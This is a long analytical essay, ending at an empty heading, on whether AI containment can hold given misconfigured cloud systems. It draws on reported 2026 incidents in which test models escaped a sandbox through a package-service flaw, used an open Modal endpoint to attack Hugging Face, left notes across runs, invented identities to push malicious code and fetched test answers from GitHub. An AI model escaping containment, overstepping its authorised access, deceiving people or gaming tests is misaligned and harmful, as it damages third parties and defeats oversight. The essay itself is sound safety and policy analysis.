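# Whether AI containment can hold when the surrounding cloud ecosystem is poorly configured

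## What containing an AI system means and who runs the cloud around it

AI containment means keeping an AI system's actions within the systems its operator has authorised. Labs that develop advanced models depend on it most when they test a model whose abilities they do not yet know. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its closed test environment and reached the public internet. It took over an application that a third party had left open without a login on a rented cloud platform, and used it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

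This account comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI ran the environment that failed first but did not control the application. Whoever controlled it had no reason to think that its missing login might one day affect an AI lab's test. Can containment hold when the organisations around a lab leave their own systems so poorly secured?

### Exit, reach and detection

The usual instrument of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which code or an AI agent runs. (An agent is a model with tools: it can run commands and use websites over many steps instead of only producing text.) The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word in much the same sense in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

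Few sandboxes are completely isolated, because the work inside them needs outside resources. OpenAI's agents had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that fetched packages for them, but no direct internet connection. Outbound access is any route by which a sandboxed program can send traffic to other networks. Transitive access is outbound access through a permitted intermediate service rather than a direct connection. The models used transitive access to get out in July, when they found and exploited a flaw in the package service.

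Containment can fail at three separate points: exit, reach and detection. Exit is when a model can first act on systems outside its authorised environment, whether it broke out or nothing blocked it. Reach is what it can use once outside. Detection covers who notices and when.

*How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, the lab that develops the Claude models, makes a distinction close to the one between exit and reach. It divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, and it reports that better safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood while the possible damage keeps growing. But Anthropic's own staff grant most of the access it discusses. A model that has left its sandbox can also use access that nobody granted, such as an application without a login or an exposed credential, meaning a password, key or access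 token that its owner has left where strangers can find it. A stepping stone is an outsider's system that serves as a base for acting against someone else, as the open application of July 2026 did.

A model's reach can stay small even when it has full internet access. In an AISI test that same month, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits ordinary good practice and human judgment with preventing the worst outcomes, though only narrowly in several cases.

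The record on detection is poor. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). AISI shut down its July test within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic learned of its three incidents, the earliest from April, only when its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face did better, catching and stopping its intruder before comparing findings with OpenAI, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

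Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that labs quickly locked down their systems after that summer, while the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. These cases support this argument. They also make it hard to treat detection as the lab's responsibility alone, since the victim may notice first or may never notice.

### Escapes, open doors and overstepping

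In 2026, the press tended to call every such event an escape. In a sandbox escape, the model gets past a barrier that its operator put in place. OpenAI's July incident was a sandbox escape because the models got past such a barrier using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when it is first exploited.

In Anthropic's three incidents, people had mistakenly left internet access open, so Claude had no barrier to bypass. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment.

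In AISI's case, the testers deliberately gave agents internet access before the runs began. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access for things the testers had never authorized, taking 19 such actions in all. AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox.

Robinson (2026), who runs the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery, warns against reading the summer's disclosures as repeats of a single escape. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, whose sandbox held. Anthropic needed somebody to check whether the machines could reach the internet. Some cases fit none of these descriptions well. When a testing firm evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, its list of permitted sites included the code-sharing site GitHub for package maintenance, and the model fetched the answers to its test from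 there. The list worked as written, but the people who wrote it had not considered what else GitHub holds.

### The layers of a cloud service

Much of what a model can reach after it leaves containment runs on rented machines. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage or software that runs on its own infrastructure. A customer is an organisation or person that runs its own software or stores its own data on that infrastructure.

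In a typical cloud service, the provider owns and guards the hardware. It also runs the software that isolates customers from one another, so that one customer's misbehaving program cannot touch another's data. Each customer runs software it has written or chosen inside its own isolated environment. The customer also controls the settings and credentials that determine who may log in, which folders are public, and what each key gives access to, although the provider creates these settings and chooses their defaults. This division of security duties is called shared responsibility, and the providers' agreements define it.

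The open application of July 2026 ran on Modal Labs, a New York platform for AI workloads. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, identified Modal as the second company in the affair. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had set up a public interface through which anyone on the internet could run code, and that Modal's own platform was sound (Claims Journal, 2026). So the failure was in the customer's layer, not the provider's, and the model did not need to break into Modal itself.

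A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system more open than its owner intended, as distinct from a flaw in the software. Suppose a clinic keeps its appointment records in a cloud folder that can be private or public. If an employee picks "public" by accident, strangers can read the records even though the software is working correctly. Only the clinic can correct this misconfiguration, and only once somebody there finds out. If the employee picks "private" and a bug in the provider's code still shows the folder to strangers, the problem is a software flaw. The clinic can do little except wait for the provider, which can repair the flaw once for every customer. But a million misconfigured folders need roughly a million separate corrections, unless the provider changes how the setting works.

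Real incidents mix misconfiguration and software flaws. Bubna's account makes the missing login sound like the only problem. OpenAI agrees that the application required no login, but adds that the model then exploited the application to take full control of the compartment where the application ran. By OpenAI's account, an open setting let the model in and weak software let it take over, and the customer was responsible for fixing both. If the customer meant the application to be open to everyone, the openness was a bad decision and not, strictly, a misconfiguration, though a model looking for somewhere to work from can use it either way.

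### Suppliers and strangers

Every lab relies on suppliers, and its choice of them matters a good deal. They include the makers of the software it installs, the cloud providers it rents from, and its evaluation partners, the outside organisations that build or run tests of its models. The lab can inspect its suppliers' work, write terms into their contracts and stop using them.

A supplier's failures can still affect several labs. Robinson notes that the security-testing firm Irregular operated the environments behind Anthropic's three incidents, a similar one at Meta, and a separate case with OpenAI models. But a lab can act on such a problem. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious records, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

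A lab has none of these powers over the surrounding ecosystem, which here means the providers, customers and public services that a model could reach after it exits containment and that owe the lab no duty. It includes Modal's customer, the companies whose systems Claude entered, and the open-source maintainer who turned down the malicious code. A lab cannot audit them in advance because it does not know which of them its model will find. It may also struggle to contact them afterwards. When Anthropic published its findings, it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

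OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, and first made contact after the breach as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. That relationship gave OpenAI a contact at Hugging Face, but it did not make Hugging Face's servers part of the test or put OpenAI in charge of their security.

### Why testers remove the safeguards

Most of the 2026 incidents began in tests of hacking ability. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that secret information, called the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method. These exercises often take place in a cyber range, a network that imitates real systems.

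A capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack something, and the instruction still applies if the model leaves the test range partway through. Good ranges also contain realistic detail, so a target that looks real gives the model no proof that it has left the exercise.

Models sold to the public are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers detect and block this sort of work. Testers switch off some of these safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. A model that refuses a task gets a low score, even though a criminal who got round the refusals might be able to use it for that task. Labs also use the results to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

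Developers differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. Anthropic ran its tests without classifiers or the usual monitoring but left the models' safety training in place. OpenAI also reduced its models' tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models still in development may lack finished safety training in any case.

Testing without safeguards removes a layer of defence. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, addresses the same situation and cautions against relying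 solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It emphasises the testing harness, its term for the controls, monitoring and supporting infrastructure around the model.

Evaluators may connect such a test to a live network because real attackers use the internet to look things up and download tools, and a model that can't do the same may look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents access for this reason, and later conceded that it had not revisited the trade-off quickly enough as models improved. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by October 2026 could resume most evaluation work under tighter network controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

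### Two answers

One view is that the lab is responsible for containment. If the model never leaves its test environment, it doesn't matter how many applications on the internet lack a login. Only the lab knows that a dangerous test is under way, and fixing its one environment is far easier than fixing millions of others. OpenAI followed this approach when it built the offline environments for training and testing that it described in October 2026. AISI's remark that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries also supports this view.

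The rival answer assumes that no boundary is perfect. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relayed a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, cannot hold a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If a sandbox failed in only one run out of 100,000, the chance of at least one exit over 141,006 independent runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed, would be about three in four. Real failures are not independent, since one bad setting can affect many runs at once. Once a model gets out, the damage depends on what lies outside the sandbox, which in Anthropic's incidents included weak passwords and services that required no login.

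Imperfect boundaries do not in themselves make the ecosystem responsible for containment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the July incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. But Cotra's remedy is models that are no longer inclined to cheat on their tests, together with rules that bind every lab, and neither depends on outsiders improving their own security. Relying on the ecosystem also assumes that better-secured outside systems would stop a capable model, or at least slow it down until somebody noticed. Hugging Face is a difficult case for that assumption. Its security team caught the intrusion unaided, but the models still got in, partly with credentials that users had left in public and partly through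 flaws that no change of settings would have fixed.

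## What security theory says about depending on others

Half a century before the 2026 incidents, computer scientists were working on how to run an untrusted program that needed other programs to do its job. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a person who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The operating system can stop the program from opening the person's other files, but it is harder to stop it from secretly passing the data to its author, and such a leak usually leaves no trace.

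Lampson defines confinement as constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. He was worried about programs leaking secrets, but preventing an AI model from taking actions across a network is much the same problem, because the model can act on a distant machine only by sending something to it.

### Isolation, trust and the package service

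The safest rule is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson thought it "quite impractical". Every program relies on the supervisor, the core of the operating system that allocates memory and processor time, and programs can use it to pass messages. For instance, one program can vary its load on the machine while another observes the slowdown. Lampson's list of possible leaks also includes the bill for the service, since the program's author gets a copy.

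Lampson proposed a second rule, transitivity, because nobody can confine the supervisor. If a confined program calls a program that the user does not trust, the user must confine that program too. Trusting a program here means believing it will neither leak the data itself nor help a confined program leak it.

Suppose a sandbox blocks all traffic except calls to one shared service that supplies software packages. The lab can satisfy Lampson's rule by confining the service too, which means stocking it in advance and disconnecting it from the internet. Agents can then install only the packages already in stock. If the lab wants the service to fetch new packages on demand, it has to leave the service connected and trust that no request, however strange, will make the service carry an agent's traffic to the outside. Even if the people who made the service had good intentions, one unknown flaw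 can let that traffic through, and OpenAI's package service had such a flaw.

The rule also applies further down the chain. A connected package service calls public software repositories that other people run. A lab cannot confine a server that someone else runs, so if it permits a route to one, it has to trust that server. The testers who let Kimi K3 use GitHub were trusting GitHub in Lampson's sense.

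Storage also makes confinement harder. Lampson assumed that a confined program would be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. A service that stores files for many users keeps data between calls, and OpenAI found that agents in separate runs had been using its package service to leave notes for one another.

Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way of listing every channel in a moderately complex system. For people who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested capping how much information a hidden channel can carry, which is easier than closing it. A cap is better at protecting secrets than at preventing actions, because a channel too slow to leak a database may still be fast enough to send a password.

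### What the early AI papers assumed about the outside

The first papers on containing AI dealt with systems far more capable than any that existed, and assumed those systems would have little contact with the outside world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. It has no package service or list of permitted websites, and its effect outside the box depends on what people do with its answers. Even so, the paper concluded only that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and that it would still be potentially dangerous.

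Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, turned to the testing of AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They define containment as preventing the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while making sure that testers can rely on what they observe. A container, in their account, should do six things:

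- prevent unintended input and output channels, which most obviously means preventing internet access;
- protect log files and debugging information from the AGI;
- support reliable checks that shut the AGI down if it misbehaves, and that it cannot remove;
- make runs reproducible, so that developers can replay odd behaviour and study it;
- allow a secure reset of the hardware after each test;
- keep tests that share hardware, or run at the same time, from communicating with each other.

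They knew of no software that did all six. OpenAI's environment in 2026 failed the requirements on channels and on test isolation.

Babcock and colleagues also recognized that a container depends on the security of whatever software the AI interacts with. In their example, an AGI playing Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score exploits bugs in the game, then bugs in the underlying computing environment, until it can run code on a server. What it discovers there, including whether the internet exists, depends on the server's configuration. The server belongs to the experimenters, though, and other people's systems appear only at the end, when the AGI might look for other Mario games with low scores.

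Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, considered containment in a laboratory. They expected an AGI to run on a cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet, and they assumed that researchers would control all the information it learned from. Their threat model includes other people's computers as things an escaped AGI might hack or copy itself onto, but it does not consider whether those computers have passwords. They warned that many scenarios allow no second chance after an escape, and if every escape is catastrophic, the security of outside systems hardly matters.

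In 2026 the outcome did depend on what the models met outside, as when an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. The assumption that an AI would be disconnected has also held up poorly. Babcock and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2016, when they warned that developers might create unintended connections to get round technical problems. They also sorted containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as virtual machines and firewalls, is about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Heavy containment, such as limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, severely hampers the work, and they doubted that labs in a race would accept it.

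### How a neighbour's carelessness discourages protection

All of this advice is for whoever builds the containment system. Whether outsiders protect their own systems is an economic question, because it depends on what they gain by it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) starts with the example of airline baggage. An airline could screen the bags it checked in, but almost no airline at the time rescreened bags transferred from other carriers. So an airline that paid for screening could still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that a careless competitor had accepted.

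Their simplest version has two identical firms, and each decides whether to pay a cost c for protection. An unprotected firm has probability p of a breach that starts on its own premises, and protection reduces that probability to zero. An unprotected neighbour can also pass on a breach, with probability q, even if the firm itself is protected. A breach from either source costs L, and a second breach adds nothing to the damage.

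If the other firm protects itself, protection is worth buying when c < pL, but if it does not, the threshold falls to c < p(1−q)L. The factor (1−q) appears because protection saves money only when the other firm has not caused the loss anyway.

Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = $1 million and c = $90,000. If its neighbour is protected, Firm A can spend $90,000 to reduce its expected loss by $100,000, so it does. If its neighbour is unprotected, the same spending reduces the expected loss by only $80,000, so Firm A doesn't invest. The table gives Firm A's expected cost.

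| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects itself | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| Firm A does not | $100,000 | $280,000 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Either both firms protect themselves and pay $90,000 each, or neither does and each expects to lose $280,000. If neither is protected, each would save $190,000 if both started protecting themselves, but a firm that did so alone would be $10,000 worse off until the other did too.

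Computer networks make the problem worse because one infected computer can infect every other computer on its network, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal show that in this case the amount worth spending on protection shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. With the figures above, a firm with ten unprotected neighbours would spend at most about $10,700. That limit is somewhat too low, since they assume q is no larger than p for computers. With q also at 0.1, the limit would be about $34,900, still far below the price of protection.

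Hugging Face was in something like the position of the careful airline, because its security depended on users who had exposed their credentials. The owner of a stepping stone has much less at stake, since an attacker who is only passing through may do the owner little damage. If the owner stood to lose $100,000 instead of $1 million, pL would be $10,000, and spending $90,000 on protection would make no sense whatever the neighbours did, so persuading them to invest first would not help.

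Liability would give the owner more reason to buy protection. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a firm that had to pay for the damage it passed on would buy protection whenever c < (p+q)L, where (p+q)L is $300,000 with the original figures. They also point out that tracing a loss to its source is expensive, as when investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. They also consider fines, subsidies, regulation, and trade associations whose members refuse to deal with unprotected firms. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), a working paper also called *Interdependent Security*, sets out conditions under which a group can tip from general neglect into general protection.

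The basic game assumes that firms know the risks and that p and q stay fixed. Neither assumption fits the ecosystem around an AI lab very well. Outsiders cannot account for tests they have not heard of. An attacker who looks for the easiest target also raises the risk for firms that remain unprotected, which gives them a reason to protect themselves that the basic game leaves out.

### The lowest point of the wall

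Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, used a city's defences to distinguish three ways safety can depend on many people's work. In the total-effort case, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everybody's labour. In the weakest-link case, whether the city falls depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

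Varian finds that with total effort or best shot, whoever has the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. With a weakest link, nobody has a reason to do more than the least motivated person, who therefore sets the level for all. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom the work is very costly.

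Exit is closest to a best-shot problem if the lab has nested its barriers, because a model then has to get through all of them and one strong barrier is enough to contain it. The lab is responsible for every barrier, so it has nobody to free-ride on. But a route that bypasses the barriers, like the open connection in Anthropic's incidents, turns exit into a weakest-link problem.

Reach is a weakest-link case. A model that needs somewhere to work from can use whichever outside system is easiest to enter, so one careless owner is enough even if thousands of others are careful. If the model is after a particular target, that target's own defences still matter, as they did at Hugging Face. Total effort doesn't fit exit or reach especially well, but it fairly describes how much a model can do once it is loose, which grows with the number of systems open to it. The public's protection also depends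 on the weakest lab, because an excellent sandbox at one lab does not protect against a model that gets out of another.

The difference affects who should pay for a failure. When security depends on total effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply liable for the losses it imposes on everyone else. That rule does not generally work when security depends on the weakest link, so Varian recommends setting a standard of due care and holding liable only those who fall below it. Under such a standard, owners in the cloud ecosystem might be liable only if they had not required a login.

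Varian also considers an adversary whose effort cancels out the defender's. If an attack costs a lot relative to the prize, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to do only enough to deter further attempts. If it is cheap, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. An AI agent that can make thousands of attempts for very little money is much closer to the second case.

### Exit multiplied by weakness

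Harm to outsiders requires an exit and at least one usable weakness outside. Suppose that a model can reach n systems and that each is weak with probability p, independently of the others. (This p describes the state of a system and is separate from the p in Kunreuther and Heal's game.) The chance that all n systems are sound is (1−p)^n, so:

chance of harm = chance of exit × [1 − (1−p)^n]

The table uses n = 9,000, roughly the number of internet targets that a Claude research model scanned in a single run, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026). The other figures are illustrative.

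| Share of systems that are weak | Chance of at least one among 9,000 | Chance of harm if the chance of exit is 1% | Chance of harm if the chance of exit is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59% | 0.59% | 0.30% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 36% | 0.36% | 0.18% |

In this formula, halving the chance of exit always halves the chance of harm, whatever the state of the ecosystem. Repairs to the ecosystem reduce harm less dependably. If one system in 1,000 is weak, about nine of the 9,000 will be, and halving that share still leaves a 98.9% chance of at least one weak system. Owners would have to reduce the share to about 1 in 13,000 to bring that chance down to 50%. Further repairs help more once weaknesses are that rare. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 cuts the chance of harm by about two fifths.

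So the lab's repair seems the better choice while weaknesses are common. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and there are several reasons to doubt that assumption.

Barriers inside the lab may fail together. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000, but only if their failures are unrelated. If a single flaw defeats both, the second barrier adds no protection against it. Babcock and colleagues reported in their 2017 guidelines that people had found a critical flaw in every major sandboxing product they examined within the previous two years. They therefore recommended combining different kinds of barriers rather than several of the same kind. Test runs can also be linked. When agents leave each other notes, a discovery in one run can help the next, so halving the number of runs may not halve the chance of an escape.

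Exit and weakness can also depend on each other. A model that breaks out of a good sandbox has shown skill and can probably use outside systems that would have stopped a weaker model, so its p is higher than that of a model that found the connection open. A stronger sandbox would then let out fewer models, but they would be the more dangerous ones, so halving the exits would reduce harm by less than half.

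The number of systems, n, is also not fixed. A model that finds nothing among 9,000 systems can try more, and even if only 1 in 20,000 is weak, there is a 98.9% chance of at least one weakness among 90,000. Outside repairs mostly delay a persistent model. It would have to try an average of 1,000 systems to find a weak one at the highest rate in the table, and 20,000 at the lowest. The delay is useful only if somebody is watching, which was often not the case in 2026.

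Clustering among the outside systems changes the result most. Many customers of one cloud provider may have accepted the same default setting or followed the same set-up guide. Suppose the 9,000 systems fall into 90 groups of 100, each either entirely weak or entirely sound. If the share of weak systems is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one weak system drops from 99.99% to 8.6%, although a single weak group gives the model a hundred weak systems at once. Halving the share then nearly halves the chance of harm, just as halving the chance of exit does. If a shared default created the groups, the provider can repair a hundred systems by changing it once.

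## What shared-responsibility agreements assign, and to whom

Cloud providers generally make each customer responsible for its own settings, even though a provider may be able to fix a hundred systems by changing one default. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced this division of duties in 2011, according to Kamp, writing for the monitoring-software company Datadog.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS and security "in" the cloud to the customer. AWS's customer agreement makes this division a contractual obligation by making customers responsible for "properly configuring and using the Services."

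### Who does what in three kinds of service

How much a customer has to do depends on what it rents. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of service. With rented infrastructure, the customer gets virtual servers, storage and networking, and installs everything else. A managed platform also includes the operating system and the tools for running programs, so the customer brings only its own code and data. Finished software, such as web-based email, is ready to use.

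If the clinic from the earlier example ran its appointment system in each of these ways, the duties would be divided roughly as follows, based mainly on NSA's description.

| Duty | Rented infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Provider patches the underlying machines; clinic patches the operating system and the application | Provider patches the operating system and platform; clinic patches its own code | Provider patches everything, including the application |
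| Isolation from other customers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Identity (who may log in) | Clinic decides, using the provider's tools | Clinic decides, using the provider's tools | Clinic decides, using the provider's tools |
| Network settings | Clinic sets the firewall | Provider runs the network; clinic restricts access between applications | Provider runs the network; clinic chooses the access settings |
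| Data | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic |

A clinic that uses cloud services has to install operating system fixes only if it rents infrastructure, and it has no patching to do if it buys finished software. Whichever service it buys, though, it decides who may log in. Google Cloud tells customers that they always remain responsible for their access policies and data, and Microsoft says the same about data, accounts and access management. Failing to require a login is therefore the customer's mistake, whether it uses infrastructure, a platform or finished software.

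NSA warns that customers often expect the provider to protect more than it does. It notes that cloud platforms "do what they're told" without anybody at the provider checking the instruction, and adds that providers are not responsible for detecting when someone exploits a customer's mistake. That leaves the customer to watch for intruders, but it is unlikely to monitor a weakness it has overlooked.

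NSA issued this advice alongside five other sheets that it wrote jointly with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The joint sheets cover identity, encryption keys, networks, data and outside firms that manage a customer's systems (CISA, 2024). They aim to help organisations secure their own cloud environments. ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard for cloud security, also gives separate guidance to providers and customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a Cloud Controls Matrix to help the two sides settle who owns each control, though the Alliance concedes that the line between them isn't always clear.

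### The versions for AI services

AI services add parties to the arrangement, since one company may train a model, another host it and a third build a product on it. Microsoft divides an AI service into a platform that runs the model, an application that calls it, and how people use the result. For finished products such as its Copilot assistant, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application. On managed AI platforms, it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration.

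The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers and the organisations around it into eight roles. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In CoSAI's example, an attacker's text tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks, the platform provider for isolation between customers, the application's developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the organisation using the chatbot for classifying the data properly. CoSAI hopes these assignments will stop companies from blaming one another.

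The rule of one accountable party per component weakens for the most autonomous agents, which matter most for containment. At the top two of six levels of autonomy, CoSAI makes the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policy. The eight roles do not include outsiders whom the system harms.

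### An open endpoint on a sandbox host

Modal, whose customer's application became a stepping stone in July 2026, rents out sandboxes for running code. Customers can publish endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests over a network. If an endpoint runs any code it receives without requiring a login, anyone on the internet can use the sandbox behind it.

On its security page as of June 2026, Modal described customers' responsibilities mostly as backups, recovery and business continuity. It also told customers to protect their data with measures such as encryption and access controls, but did not mention endpoints. A customer whose sandbox held no data worth stealing could have read the page without learning that an open endpoint was dangerous to other people.

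By November the page was much more specific. Modal now tells customers: "Decide which endpoints you expose and how they are authenticated." Modal commits to isolating sandboxes, supplying tools for controlling access, and patching its own platform. For critical flaws, it commits to patching within 24 hours of a fix becoming available. Customers have to patch their own code and monitor their own applications. Customers who run untrusted code should also limit its outbound access and keep credentials away from it.

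Under this list, the customer was responsible for the July failure. The customer's code also had a vulnerability, Modal's technology chief said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Requiring a login would have kept the model out of the sandbox. Once it got in, limits on outbound access might still have stopped it from using the sandbox against Hugging Face.

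Alibaba Cloud divides responsibility much as Modal does. Its *Shared Responsibility*, written for a service that runs AI-generated code, requires users to add authentication, expiry dates and access limits to anything they expose to the public internet. It also lists the risk that sandboxed code might scan other networks or reach third-party sites. It expects users to control that risk, but does not say what they or Alibaba Cloud owe the owners of those sites.

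The customer owes its contractual duties to the host. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) bars customers from letting any third party use the service or access it directly. An endpoint that runs anyone's code arguably breaks that term, though the customer could reply that visitors were using its application, not Modal's service. If Modal decides that a customer has broken the agreement, it may suspend the customer, normally after notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice in an emergency. Hugging Face could not have invoked the term because it was not a party to the agreement.

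### What a stranger can ask for

A contract generally gives rights only to the people who made it, unless they meant somebody else to benefit. Hugging Face had no such contract with Modal's customer, so nobody had promised it anything under a shared-responsibility agreement. An outsider might get protection or compensation in other ways, but each has a gap.

Acceptable-use terms are the contract terms that come closest to protecting outsiders. AWS forbids customers to use its services to violate the security of any network or computer, or to "facilitate or allow others" to do so. It also treats anything a customer permits or helps someone else to do as the customer's own act. A customer who carelessly leaves a sandbox open may have "allowed" an attack, although the word could also be read to require that the customer knew about it. Under either reading, the customer is accountable to AWS,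 which says it may investigate violations but does not promise outsiders that it will.

Someone who isn't a provider's customer can still report an attack to its abuse desk, which handles complaints about what customers do with the service. People who write to AWS can expect to hear when it has finished investigating, but it won't share the details. An abuse desk may get an attack stopped, but it is much less useful to a victim who wants to know who opened the sandbox, what the intruder did there or who should pay. The victim also has to notice the attack and identify the right provider before reporting it, and two of the companies that Claude entered in 2026 had noticed nothing.

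Negligence law offers the most direct route to compensation because it does not depend on a contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing, which is a serious obstacle for the victim of an attack through a stepping stone.

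Two older cases show how the argument could go. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Britain's House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable to its neighbours after vandals started a fire that spread. The owner had not known of vandals' earlier attempts to start fires there. But in *Ross v Hartman* (1943), a US appeals court held a truck's owner liable after somebody took the truck and ran over the plaintiff. The owner's agent had left it unattended with the key in the ignition, which a traffic ordinance forbade.

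An endpoint that runs anyone's code is more like the truck, since it gives a stranger the use of a machine that can do harm elsewhere. But the truck's owner had broken a public safety rule, while Modal's list of duties is only a company's documentation. A court might treat it as some evidence of reasonable care or give it no weight. The endpoint's owner could say that nobody expected an AI model to get out of a lab's test and find it. That defence seems weak, because human attackers have long used other people's machines this way, so the owner needed to foresee only an intruder of some kind.

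Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and much of a hacked company's loss is the money it spends on investigation and rebuilding. The lab is a more obvious defendant because it chose to run the test and its model carried out the attack.

If a victim won damages from the endpoint's owner, the host would bear little of the cost. Modal and its customers cap their liability to each other at the previous twelve months' fees, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A customer that paid $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000 from Modal, however much it owed the victim. The cap does not bind the victim, who could sue Modal directly but would have to show that Modal itself had been careless. Kunreuther and Heal's argument that liability encourages protection applies only to whoever bears the cost, and under these terms that is seldom the host, which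 can change a setting for all its customers.

ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors and security staff, compares the user of an AI service to a driver, who is responsible for an accident if they speed. The comparison leaves out how road law protects victims. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance that pays the people they injure, and register cars so that victims can trace the owner. The owner of an open endpoint does not have to insure or register it.

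Data-protection law does create duties to outsiders, but they are owed to the people whose personal data an organisation holds. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a personal-data breach must usually tell its regulator within 72 hours, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Modal promises to notify a customer within 48 hours of learning that a breach has affected the customer's personal data. A compromised system used as a stepping stone may hold no personal data, and an intruder could then use it to attack a third company without triggering any of these duties.

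Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, saw the July incident mainly as a sign of how hard autonomous systems are to govern, oversee and investigate. It added that the risk extends to vendors, contracts and supply chains, because an escaped agent can reach other organisations' systems. It advised companies to ask their cloud and sandbox vendors whether contracts require notice when an incident elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them, and to check that their own staff have not exposed endpoints without a login. The firm did not say who, if anyone, owed Hugging Face compensation. Its advice on notice would help another customer on the same platform more than a company with no contract there. The firm also emphasised logs, which would matter in any lawsuit because a victim has to prove which system did what. OpenAI took roughly ten days after the escape to trace the activity to its own test.

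### Who answers for an unsafe default

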